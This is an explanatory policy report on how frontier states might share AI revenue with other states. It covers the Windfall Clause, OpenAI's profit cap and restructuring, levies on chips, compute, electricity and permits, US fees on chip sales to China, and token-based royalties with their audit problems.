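# Sharing AI revenue between states: compute levies, royalties and dividend formulas

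## What sharing AI revenue between states means

Sharing AI revenue between states means that frontier states, which host the firms developing the most capable AI models, would regularly pay other states a share of what those models earn, under a rule both sides know in advance. No such scheme exists. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the frontier states in January 2025 were mainly the United States and China, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also trying to reach the frontier. The recipients would mainly be non-developing states, which do not develop frontier AI because they have agreed not to or because they cannot.

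Shared revenue differs from aid and donations because the payer owes it. Under a rule, the recipient can work out what it is due, and a payer that does not pay is in breach. By contrast, an AI company that gives money to clinics in Malawi can stop next year, and a parliament can cut its aid budget at the next vote. A shipment of chips or cheap access to a chatbot may be worth a great deal to the recipient, but neither is money, and the supplier can often withdraw them.

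International law already requires states to share some revenue. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, they must share revenue from mining on the outer continental shelf, which lies within their own jurisdiction, through a multilateral mechanism. The precedent is modest because, according to Morgera (2017) in *Fair and Equitable Benefit Sharing*, the precise rules and procedures still did not exist thirty-five years after the treaty.

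### The basic tax terms

To illustrate the terms, suppose an American developer sells Kenyan hospitals $100 million worth of access to its AI models in a year and makes a $20 million profit on those sales.

The *base* of a charge is the quantity it applies to, which here could be the $100 million of sales, the $20 million of profit, or the chips that ran the model. A *taxing right* is a state's recognised entitlement to tax particular income or sales. Kenya has one over these sales if other states accept its claim. The United States taxes the $20 million under *residence taxation*, because the developer is American, while Kenya taxes it under *source taxation*, because the income arose there. If both states tax the profit and neither grants relief for the other's tax, the developer pays twice on the same profit.

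A *use royalty* is a payment proportional to a model's use or sales, which the developer owes whether or not it makes a profit. At 2 percent, the royalty on the Kenyan sales is $2 million. The *incidence* of a charge is who bears it once prices and wages have adjusted. If the developer raises its prices to recover the $2 million, the hospitals bear the royalty, even though the developer pays it. Customers in poor countries can therefore bear a charge meant to help those countries. A *pool* is money that several payers contribute and a rule divides among recipient states. For example, American and Chinese payments go into one account, and an *allocation formula* calculates Kenya's share from facts such as population and income.

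### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early proposal for sharing AI profits worldwide, involved companies but not states. It suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise, well before they grow rich, to give away a large part of any enormous profit. In a 2019 talk with the same title, O'Keefe traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* ends with a "common good principle" that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

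The mechanism resembles a progressive income tax, except that the brackets are shares of gross world product, the world economy's total output. A firm's bracket depends on its annual pre-tax profit divided by world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offered an illustrative schedule and applied it to a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output would be $268 trillion at 2010 prices, according to a forecast by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

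| Profit as a share of world output | Share of that slice owed | Owed on a $5 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion on the next $2,412 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2,320 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of the profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had profits above the lowest bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that had reached the 20 percent rate.

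That remoteness was deliberate. A promise to give away money that a firm will probably never earn costs its shareholders little today, so directors can defend it in an American court, and the firm gains goodwill from staff, customers and governments immediately. The firm has to promise early, because signing becomes expensive once a windfall looks likely, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive.

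Their report also considered how a signatory might escape its obligation. A firm could book its profit in a subsidiary, a parent or a sister company that never signed. The report proposed binding the parent and counting the whole group's profits, wherever it earns them. Selling the AI system to an unbound buyer would not help either, because the sale price would count as profit. These are decent answers in principle, but O'Keefe and colleagues did not claim to have found every loophole, and they conceded that a firm of that size might overpower the courts.

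The threshold is the harder problem. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the Clause acts only after wealth has become extremely concentrated, at which point its owner could overturn the promise or ignore it. The essay adds that governments would probably break up or nationalise such a company before it paid anything. (It also understates the sum. It has a firm with profits of 10 percent of world output giving away about 1.81 percent of them, but that figure is a share of world output. The firm would give away about 18 percent of its profits.)

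The Clause suits a world in which one firm dominates, and it would raise almost nothing in a competitive industry. If ten firms each had profits equal to 0.9 percent of world output, all of them would stay below the 20 percent bracket, and together they would owe less than 1 percent of their profits. A single firm with the same total profits, 9 percent of world output, would owe nearly 18 percent of them.

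### What became of the firms' promises

OpenAI (2019), a leading developer, adopted something close to a Windfall Clause when it created a for-profit arm. It capped what investors and employees could earn and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors.

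The online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would instead rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 200 times within four years.

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary stock. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the old structure had made sense when one dominant developer seemed likely, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for the systems it wants to build). This is the ten-firm problem from the payer's side. Access to capital was another reason. Fortune (2025) reported Altman's view that having more of it would make acquisitions easier.

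A shareholding replaced the cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company after the reorganisation of October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. A shareholding has one advantage over a cap: it gains value whenever the company does, not only above a distant threshold. But the Foundation decides where the money goes, and no state has a claim on any of it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a first commitment of $25 billion to health research and to technical work on making society resilient to AI.

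Wealth on paper also turns into payments slowly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* reports that the Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, roughly one four-thousandth of its holding at the end of that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation received its present stake only in late October, but a government could not have planned a budget around that stake.

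Newer pledges are also voluntary. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI was exploring ways to share profits. Five percent of a leading developer could become a very large sum, but it would still be a gift on terms set by the company.

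### From promises to public collection

States can compel payment from every firm in their territory, including those that would never sign a voluntary clause. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) places the Windfall Clause midway between philanthropy and taxation. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves thought that compliance with a tax might be higher, and tentatively recommended replacing the Clause with a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax if one ever came about.

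A national tax on AI companies would probably not spread the benefits widely. It mostly benefits the citizens of the country that levies it, and the companies are in countries that are already rich. Other countries have to tax AI income from outside, which many governments cannot do. Public collection makes unwilling companies pay, but a state that taxes its frontier AI companies must then send part of the revenue abroad, which its government may be unwilling to do.

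### Money compared with chips and access

Money is one of several things that frontier states could share. Dennis and colleagues use the term "benefit sharing" for any effort to help people in other countries get the economic and other benefits of AI, and get them sooner. They sort the options into three groups. States and firms can share the resources used to develop AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. They can share access to finished systems, through subsidies, lower prices in poor countries or openly released models. Or they can share financial proceeds, meaning a part of company profits or tax revenue.

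The main argument for sharing proceeds rather than access is flexibility. A government can spend cash on AI services, roads or nurses, so it may prefer cash to AI access of equal value. Access is also worth less where basic infrastructure is missing, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet.

Sharing revenue is also less dangerous than sharing access to AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to powerful systems, or to the means of building them, could help people misuse AI and push developers to race. Transferring money doesn't directly give anyone a dangerous model, but recipients could use it to buy chips, so an agreement to limit AI development would have to watch for that.

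Dennis and colleagues point out that a large transfer tied to a single technology would be unusual, and that no one knows when payments should start or how large they should be. Company directors owe duties to shareholders, which makes large-scale voluntary giving legally awkward, though a tax would avoid this problem. If outsiders pay citizens directly, they may seem to be deciding how another country spends its resources, while payment through governments raises worries about transparency and political interference. A summary of the report by Clare, Manning and Dennis adds that money may do little for countries that want to help build AI and influence its direction.

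Sharing may also be redundant because markets will spread the benefits unaided. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also distinguishes this passive spread from deliberate sharing. Dennis and colleagues give evidence of passive spread, citing falling prices and hundreds of millions of downloads of Meta's open Llama 2 model across more than 150 countries. However, this evidence is about use, and a case for sharing proceeds rests on profit. A farmer in Ethiopia may gain from a cheap model while the profit on it still goes to California.

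*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, December 2025) defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The earlier GovAI report treats the spread of dangerous capabilities as a hazard that a sharing plan must manage. The framework makes preventing that spread a condition of sharing, so a state that takes the money and technology also has a duty to limit what it builds or passes on.

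### Reducing poverty, or buying agreement

These proposals have two purposes, which call for different schemes. One is to reduce poverty. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to World Bank figures quoted by Dennis and colleagues. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to make it. They base this claim on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, the shared stock of human knowledge and the injustice of global economic institutions. They concede that the argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met. If that were the only ground, payments would taper off as a country grew richer. They also see some advantages in providing technology rather than cash, given the conditions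 and distortions that come with foreign aid.

The other purpose is to persuade states to join an agreement that limits AI development. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a geopolitical motive, with a state's access to benefits depending on whether it follows safety rules. A country that agrees not to build frontier AI gives up possible income and power, and a share of the revenue would compensate it.

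Suppose that two states do not develop frontier AI. One has 100 million poor people and no prospect of training a frontier model. The other has 5 million rich people, cheap electricity and good engineers, and could enter the race within a few years. A scheme meant to reduce poverty would send nearly all the money to the poor state. A scheme meant to secure an agreement would have to offer the rich state at least what it gives up by staying out of the race, and that aim alone would justify only a very small payment to the poor state.

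The two kinds of payment need different conditions as well as different amounts. Payments to help the poor should continue even when their government is in a dispute with Washington or Beijing, but payments for compliance must stop when compliance stops, or they give states no reason to comply. The power to stop payments can also be used to coerce. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could use benefit sharing to press poorer countries into bad bargains, and they cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time. A single pool can serve both purposes only if its formula gives weight to both need and forgone capability, and spending more on one leaves less for the other.

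### The choices in order

A designer must first choose the base, which is what the levy or royalty is charged on. It could be compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), the use or sale of models, or profit. Choosing profit raises the dispute over which state holds the taxing right. The base and the rate together determine how much money the scheme raises, and therefore whether the rest of it is worth setting up. Someone must then collect the money and move it across borders.

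The designer must next choose an allocation formula. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues asked whether all states should receive equal shares, whether shares should follow population, and whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner. Dennis and colleagues asked almost the same questions in 2025, still without answers. The designer must also decide whether the money goes to governments or, as some propose, to individuals as a global dividend, and whether to pay it out at once or build up a fund. Finally, the designer must explain why a frontier state would sign, and why it would still be paying ten years later, given that most rich countries have never met the UN's target for foreign aid.

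## Charging for compute: chips, computation, electricity and permits

Compute is easier to locate than the rest of the AI business. A developer can copy a model to another country in minutes, but the chips that run it are expensive, a few firms sell most of them, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. In *Taxing AI to serve public good*, O'Neil (2025) therefore regards energy, chips and compute time as the most practical bases for an AI tax. A government could charge for the sale of chips, for the computation they perform or for the electricity they use. It could also cap the number of chips and auction permits to add more.

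### One data centre under four charges

Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 AI chips. Each chip costs $30,000, rents for $2.50 an hour, runs 80 percent of the time and lasts five years. It draws 1.4 kilowatts while running, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. These are round numbers for illustration.

A charge of 5 cents per chip-hour adds 2 percent to the rental price. The chips work for about 701 million hours a year (100,000 × 8,760 × 0.8), so the charge raises about $35 million a year, or $175 million over the chips' life. The other bases would raise the same total, ignoring interest, at these rates:

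| Base | Quantity over five years | Rate that raises $175 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $3 billion, at purchase | 5.8% of the price |
| Chip-hours | 3.5 billion hours | 5 cents an hour |
| Electricity | 4.9 billion kilowatt-hours | 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Permits | 100,000, before installation | About $1,750 per chip |

If power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity charge adds 45 percent to the data centre's power bill, but that bill is less than 5 percent of rental income, so the burden is still $35 million a year. The charges differ more in timing. Sales charges and permits raise money before a chip has earned anything, and their revenue rises and falls with construction booms. Charges on chip-hours and electricity bring in steadier income, which suits a government that wants to fund regular expenses such as nurses' pay.

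### Sales of chips

A charge on sales is the simplest to measure. The seller adds up its invoices, which auditors already check, and pays the charge when it delivers the chips. Nvidia, the largest seller, had data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, so a 1 percent charge would have raised about $1.1 billion. Its gross margin was about 75 percent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia could easily absorb a small charge, though it might raise its prices instead.

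Some chips would escape the levy. A company that designs chips for its own data centres, as Google does, makes no sale, so the rule would have to assign those chips a value. Chips already in use would not be charged. Sellers can also design chips to fall below a performance threshold. In 2025 China could buy Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had built to stay within American export limits, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

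### The American charge on sales to China

The nearest working example began in August 2025, when the US government let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD sell its MI308 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The money was to go directly to the US Treasury. By late 2025 the government was also allowing Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, for 25 percent of the revenue.

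Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in December 2026 how he and President Trump arrived at that rate. Trump opened at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Huang accepted when Trump decided on 25, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Asked about possible sales of the newer Blackwell chips, Huang said Nvidia would pay the same 25 percent if the government requested it.

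Charging a fee on chip exports is legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Huang described a licence that permits Nvidia to ship chips in return for payment, and O'Neil says the original fee is technically an export control. In January 2026 Trump also imposed a 25 percent import duty on certain advanced chips, including the H200, under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds (Thomson Reuters, *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority*, 2026).

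The proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial uses and the public sector. It also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that enter the United States on their way elsewhere. The proclamation does not mention China, but RegFollower, a tax news service, links the duty to tighter controls on the chip trade with China. Nvidia's chips come largely from Taiwan, so the duty can apply to one bound for China only if it passes through the United States, and the export licence would have to require that route.

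There appears to be no public figure for the money collected, but it is probably small. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) disclosed requests to sell 3.4 million chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, including nearly 580,000 H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, those H200s would bring Nvidia $17 billion and the Treasury more than $4 billion. But the records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

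Other evidence also suggests that few chips have moved. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China then began to admit some chips under its own import licences. In August James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving them, but that most of each company's American-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. He also reported that Chinese-made chips had taken much of the market. In November Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter.

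Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25 percent charge on all of it would raise about $25 billion a year, but only if both governments allowed the sales and Chinese buyers still wanted the chips. China's import controls and its own chip industry have probably reduced the receipts more than the fee has.

As a model for sharing revenue, the American charge has two further weaknesses. First, two men negotiated the rate and one of them could reopen the negotiation, so a recipient state could not plan around it. Second, Chinese customers or Nvidia's shareholders bear the charge and the US Treasury keeps the proceeds, while the import duty exempts the American data centres that would make up most of a real sharing scheme's base.

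### Operations and chip-hours

A government could instead charge for computation when it happens. The unit could be the *operation*, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, or the *chip-hour*, one chip working for one hour. The data-centre operator would report the quantity and pay each month or quarter, then recover what it could from the developers who rent its chips.

Cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use and whether it goes to training a model or running one, according to *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). The paper favors a tax on model output but concedes that a tax on computing operations may be easier to audit. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order both set thresholds in operations, so regulators have some experience with the unit.

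A firm can avoid the charge by downloading an open model and running it on its own chips, with no cloud company to report the usage. Irwin and colleagues discuss both an international registry of advanced chips and secure hardware that could verify what a chip has done. With a registry, a government could also bill each chip's owner for a standard number of hours of use. In the example above, the bill would be $350 per chip per year. This is easy to collect, but owners pay the same whether their chips are busy or idle.

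Efficiency is a more basic problem. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website. If improvements halve the number of operations it needs to produce 1,000 tokens of output, the customer gets the same code, but a tax on operations raises half as much.

If an operations tax raises $35 million in its first year, and developers halve the operations per answer in each of the next five years, it raises only $1.1 million in the sixth year for the same number of answers. But the data centre would probably sell more answers, because chips are too expensive to leave idle. If it kept its chips as busy as before, the tax would still raise $35 million, but on 32 times the output. A recipient state would then get the same amount each year, which would be a shrinking share of what AI produces.

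A fixed charge per chip-hour collects less for the same work as chips get faster and models become more efficient. Suppose the charge is 5 cents an hour on a chip that rents for $2.50, or 2 percent of the rental price. If a new chip does three times the work and rents for $5, the same 5 cents is 1 percent of the rental price and a third as much per operation. A tax on operations would keep up with faster chips, but not with more efficient models. A percentage of the rental price would adjust automatically, but a company that owns its data centres pays no rent. The tax authority would have to estimate one, and the company would dispute the estimate.

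The alternative is to raise the rate regularly. In an international scheme, payers would have to agree to each increase or accept an automatic formula from the start, and they would gain from delay.

### Electricity

Electricity has the advantage that utilities already meter it. They could add the charge to the data centre's bill, so the tax authority would need no access to the computers. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use.

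A data centre's electricity meter does not show how much of the power is used for AI. The same building may store family photographs, process bank payments and train a frontier model. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine, whose results indirectly generate data for training AI. It is unclear whether the electricity used for an ordinary search should then count as part of AI. A government could avoid the question by taxing all large data centres, but it would then tax banks and hospitals for a purpose that has little to do with them.

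The tax could fall on reserved capacity, the amount of power that a data centre books in advance, instead of on use. Ohio has a similar charge, though it is a utility tariff, not a tax. Large data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This makes the income predictable and discourages speculative bookings. Faivre and Cen are less sure how a tax on reserved capacity would affect AI companies of different sizes than they are about a tax on use, which rises roughly with the scale of a company's operations.

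Data-centre operators could avoid an electricity tax by building their own power stations, unless the law requires meters on those too. They could also buy chips that do more work per kilowatt-hour. This would help the climate and the grid but reduce revenue, just as more efficient models reduce revenue from a tax on computing operations.

### Auctioned permits and Plan A

A permit auction limits how much compute firms can install and lets bidding set the price, whereas a levy sets the price and lets firms decide how much to buy. Firms pay for permits before they install chips, and inspectors check that the chips match the permits. If the cap is tight, better software may increase revenue, because firms can earn more from each chip and will bid more for the right to add one.

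The most detailed plan for such permits is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let robot and compute production grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Demand for robots far exceeds the cap, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

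In the forecast, the American government distributes most of the revenue from compute and robot permit fees to all American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, the dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, which interviewed two members of the project, gives a figure of $10 million by 2040.

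The 2032 figures are at least roughly consistent. There are about 270 million American adults, so $45,000 each comes to $12 trillion. If the number of robots quadruples that year to 80 million, permits for the 60 million new ones at $200,000 each would also bring in $12 trillion, before any fees for compute.

Such sums depend on the scenario's extraordinary economic growth and on a cap well below what firms want to build. A cap above what firms would have built anyway raises no money. The scenario also assumes that America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves naturally, as *Introducing Plan A* on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains.

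The dividend leaves less than half of the fees for all other purposes, including any payments to states outside the deal. Reserving 1 percent of $12 trillion for those states would give them $120 billion a year. But the agreement would need to include that share from the start, because American adults who expect a rising dividend would resist giving up part of it later.

There is no obvious rule for setting the American and Chinese caps. China has about four times as many people, so equal caps per person would allow it four times as much compute, although the United States now has more. Caps in proportion to existing stocks would preserve the American lead in compute, which China would object to, and the Chinese lead in robots, which the United States would object to. The caps also determine how many permits each government can sell, so the two governments would be negotiating over revenue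 as well as power.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a related criticism of Plan A's safety rules. In the scenario, countries ban a training practice when a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The essay objects that this merely gives the United States and China a well-informed way to use force. Caps with no underlying rule would have the same defect, and states with no chips to bargain with would suffer most from it.

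Firms could also try to avoid permits by assembling ordinary consumer hardware, which the caps do not cover. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips approached about twice its current level, Plan A would bring those chips under cap-and-trade, redesign them so they cannot train AI, or both.

A permit scheme raises public money for a pool only if the government sells the permits when it issues them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in permits for the computation used to run models, mainly to cut emissions and reward efficient firms, including smaller ones. In such a market, a firm that needs less computation sells its spare permits to one that needs more, and the money passes between companies.

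### Moving the data centre

Charges on chip-hours and electricity depend on where the computer is, so a company can avoid them by building elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues expect AI companies to look for places with low taxes, as do Faivre and Cen. A user in Nairobi may not notice whether a model runs in Virginia or Norway, and a developer can train it almost anywhere with enough power.

At the example's rate, leaving the taxing country would save $35 million a year, which is little compared with $3 billion worth of chips and would rarely justify moving a working data centre. New data centres are more mobile, because companies already shop around for cheap power when choosing a site, and a tax of 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour would matter as much as an equal difference in power prices.

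A charge on the chip seller is harder to avoid by installing chips abroad. If the United States charged Nvidia on all its sales, an American customer would gain nothing by putting its chips in Norway. To avoid the charge, the customer would have to buy from a seller outside the scheme, so China's participation matters.

If the United States and China both taxed compute, other states could still compete to host untaxed data centres. Some of them might collect a share of the pooled revenue while helping companies avoid the charge. An agreement could require every recipient to levy the same charge on data centres in its territory or lose its payments. Security might also matter more than tax in deciding where to build. In Plan A, American data centres end up in Mongolia under an arrangement that lets rival powers destroy each other's compute if the deal collapses.

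Most states that don't develop AI cannot solve the problem by taxing compute themselves. Irwin and colleagues describe a "Compute North" of rich countries that have the advanced chips and a "Compute South" that rents them. A state with no large data centres has almost nothing to tax, however high its rate. A compute levy can therefore help such a state only if the states with the chips collect the money and pass it on.

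### Taxing an input or an output

Economists usually prefer to tax final consumption rather than inputs such as compute, because a charge on an input encourages firms to use less of it even when that makes production more expensive. A charge on compute also applies to every use of AI, whether the model writes advertisements or reads X-rays. Irwin and colleagues follow this reasoning when they propose to tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue that any tax aimed specifically at AI risks inefficiency and that its burden ultimately falls on people, so governments should instead tax the unusually high profits of the digital economy.

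Inputs such as chips and electricity are more practical to tax than robots or tokens because chip sales are invoiced and electricity use is metered. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that governments want to tax AI but struggle to define what they would be taxing. In that report, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked how anyone would count one robot or identify one token.

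An economic argument also supports focusing on compute in the long run. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy whose output requires physical capital, including chips and robots, and mental work by humans or AI. Once AI can do all the essential mental work and becomes abundant, hardware is the bottleneck, and its share of income rises towards 100 percent. Only policies that reach the owners of the hardware can then reduce inequality much. This result depends on AI replacing people in all essential tasks, and it supports taxing the income from compute more than charging a flat fee per chip-hour. In the model, if foreigners own 90 percent of a country's hardware, 90 percent of the income from that hardware leaves the country before any tax.

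The annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in October 2026 included a forum on whether governments should put special taxes on AI, including on compute, energy or subscriptions to AI services. According to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026), a report in Thai, the main dilemma is that taxes on chips, computing power or AI services could limit job losses by slowing the replacement of workers, but would also delay gains in productivity and wages.

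Whether a levy should deter companies from buying chips depends on the purpose of the revenue-sharing scheme. If the purpose is to slow AI development, deterrence is the intended effect, although it shrinks the pool of money to share. If the purpose is to reduce poverty, deterrence is purely a loss, because poor countries receive less money and wait longer for useful AI.

The forum also heard from Adrian Brown, founder of the Windfall Trust, who described a simulation of how much revenue OECD countries could lose without new taxes. It assumes, rather than forecasts, that AI displaces about 30 percent of workers over ten years. Government revenue falls by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent once the simulation includes income and profits that move abroad. A country that buys its AI from abroad has customers but few chips to tax in response.

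## Charging royalties on the use of models

A country with many AI customers but few chips can tax what its customers buy. Developers meter most paid use in tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads and writes, and they usually know which country each customer they bill is in. Moving the data centre from Virginia to Norway does not change those bills. A charge on use also raises money from developers that make no profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no American federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

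### Who keeps the money

Suppose a student in Nairobi pays a 10 percent charge on an AI subscription. If the charge is a consumption tax, Kenya keeps the money. If it is a use royalty, the developer pays the money into a common pool, and Kenya receives a share set by the allocation formula. Kenya then gives up the revenue from its own students but gains a claim on the royalties from students in Chicago and Tokyo.

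Most current proposals are consumption taxes, or at least would keep the revenue in the country that collects it. All 34 taxes in Ramzanali's survey are local, state or federal. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to tax AI tokens in the United States. The revenue would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. That same month, *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026) presented a token tax as a possible source of revenue for the British budget.

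Irwin and colleagues want countries that rent their computing power from abroad to benefit from AI taxes too. But under their plan each country taxes its own users, and no country pays another.

### How a token tax works

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the token bill. At a rate of 10 percent, an AI company that bills a user $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents.

The developer owes the tax, but the compute provider, which runs the model for the developer, records the billed tokens, calculates the tax and reports it to the government. The tax authority can compare the provider's logs with the developer's own figures. Irwin and colleagues would give the same duties to a company that both develops the model and owns the data centre, but the authority would then have no independent record. A poor country has a further difficulty, because the compute provider is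 probably abroad and may ignore its requests.

The tax applies only to final consumption, so a business that buys AI to produce something else is exempt. One contributor quoted on TaxProf Blog would tax a person who writes a love letter with ChatGPT but not a person who builds an advertising campaign with it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *The future of tax policy* that without the exemption, taxes would accumulate along the supply chain. If a translator, a publisher and a bookshop all paid tax on their AI tools and raised their prices to recover it, the price of a book would include all three taxes.

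Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI companies whose revenue is below a threshold, to protect small domestic firms. For a poor country, it matters a great deal whether the threshold applies to worldwide or local revenue. A local threshold of $100 million would exempt a developer that sells $100 billion worldwide but only $50 million in that country. Irwin and colleagues also suggest phasing the tax in once AI profits become very large. A poor country would then lose much of the advantage of a charge on use, which can raise money before those profits arrive.

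Casar's bill differs because its purpose is to respond to layoffs. According to PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, the rates start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for transactions, and rise with unemployment. Casar's office says a company that runs an open model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Irwin and colleagues would leave business uses like this untaxed.

### Checking the count

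A developer that wants to pay less in royalties could charge users for one number of tokens and report a lower number to the authorities. Irwin and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the same text often has more than one valid split, so the developer can report one with fewer tokens. It can also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it names. Many models produce hidden reasoning tokens, which neither the user nor an outside auditor sees.

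The proposal has three stages of audit, and each begins if the one before it fails:

1. **Outside checks.** The compute provider compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without access to the inside of the model. Possible aids include statistical watermarks in the output, estimates of hidden reasoning based on questions and answers, and secure hardware that confirms the count while the model runs.
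2. **Standard rates.** The auditor charges the developer for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses. The idea comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on a standard price instead of the one they report. An independent commission would have to keep the averages up to date, and auditors would still have to confirm which model the developer ran.
3. **Full inspection.** The law requires the developer to show outside auditors how the model generates its output. Developers would probably object that this exposes their trade secrets.

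Irwin and colleagues call the outside checks and the standard rates unsolved problems. They intend full inspection to be a last resort, but it is the only stage that would work for now.

A royalty on revenue is much simpler to administer than one on tokens. If a customer pays $20, a 10 percent royalty is $2, however many tokens the developer counts. To reduce it, the developer must hide income, and tax auditors already know how to compare invoices with bank records. The token count matters more when the charge is a fixed sum per token, or when the service has no clear price. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that his tax would apply to tokens or AI sales revenue, whichever is higher, so that companies could not escape it by redefining a token.

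Token counts also vary between languages. Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Amharic. At the same price per token, the Amharic speaker pays three times as much for the sentence and three times as much tax. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for different languages. Taxing Amharic at 3.3 percent and English at 10 percent would equalise the tax, though the service itself would still cost three times as much in Amharic. They worry less about differences between developers' tokenizers, because a tax per token gives every developer a reason to use fewer tokens.

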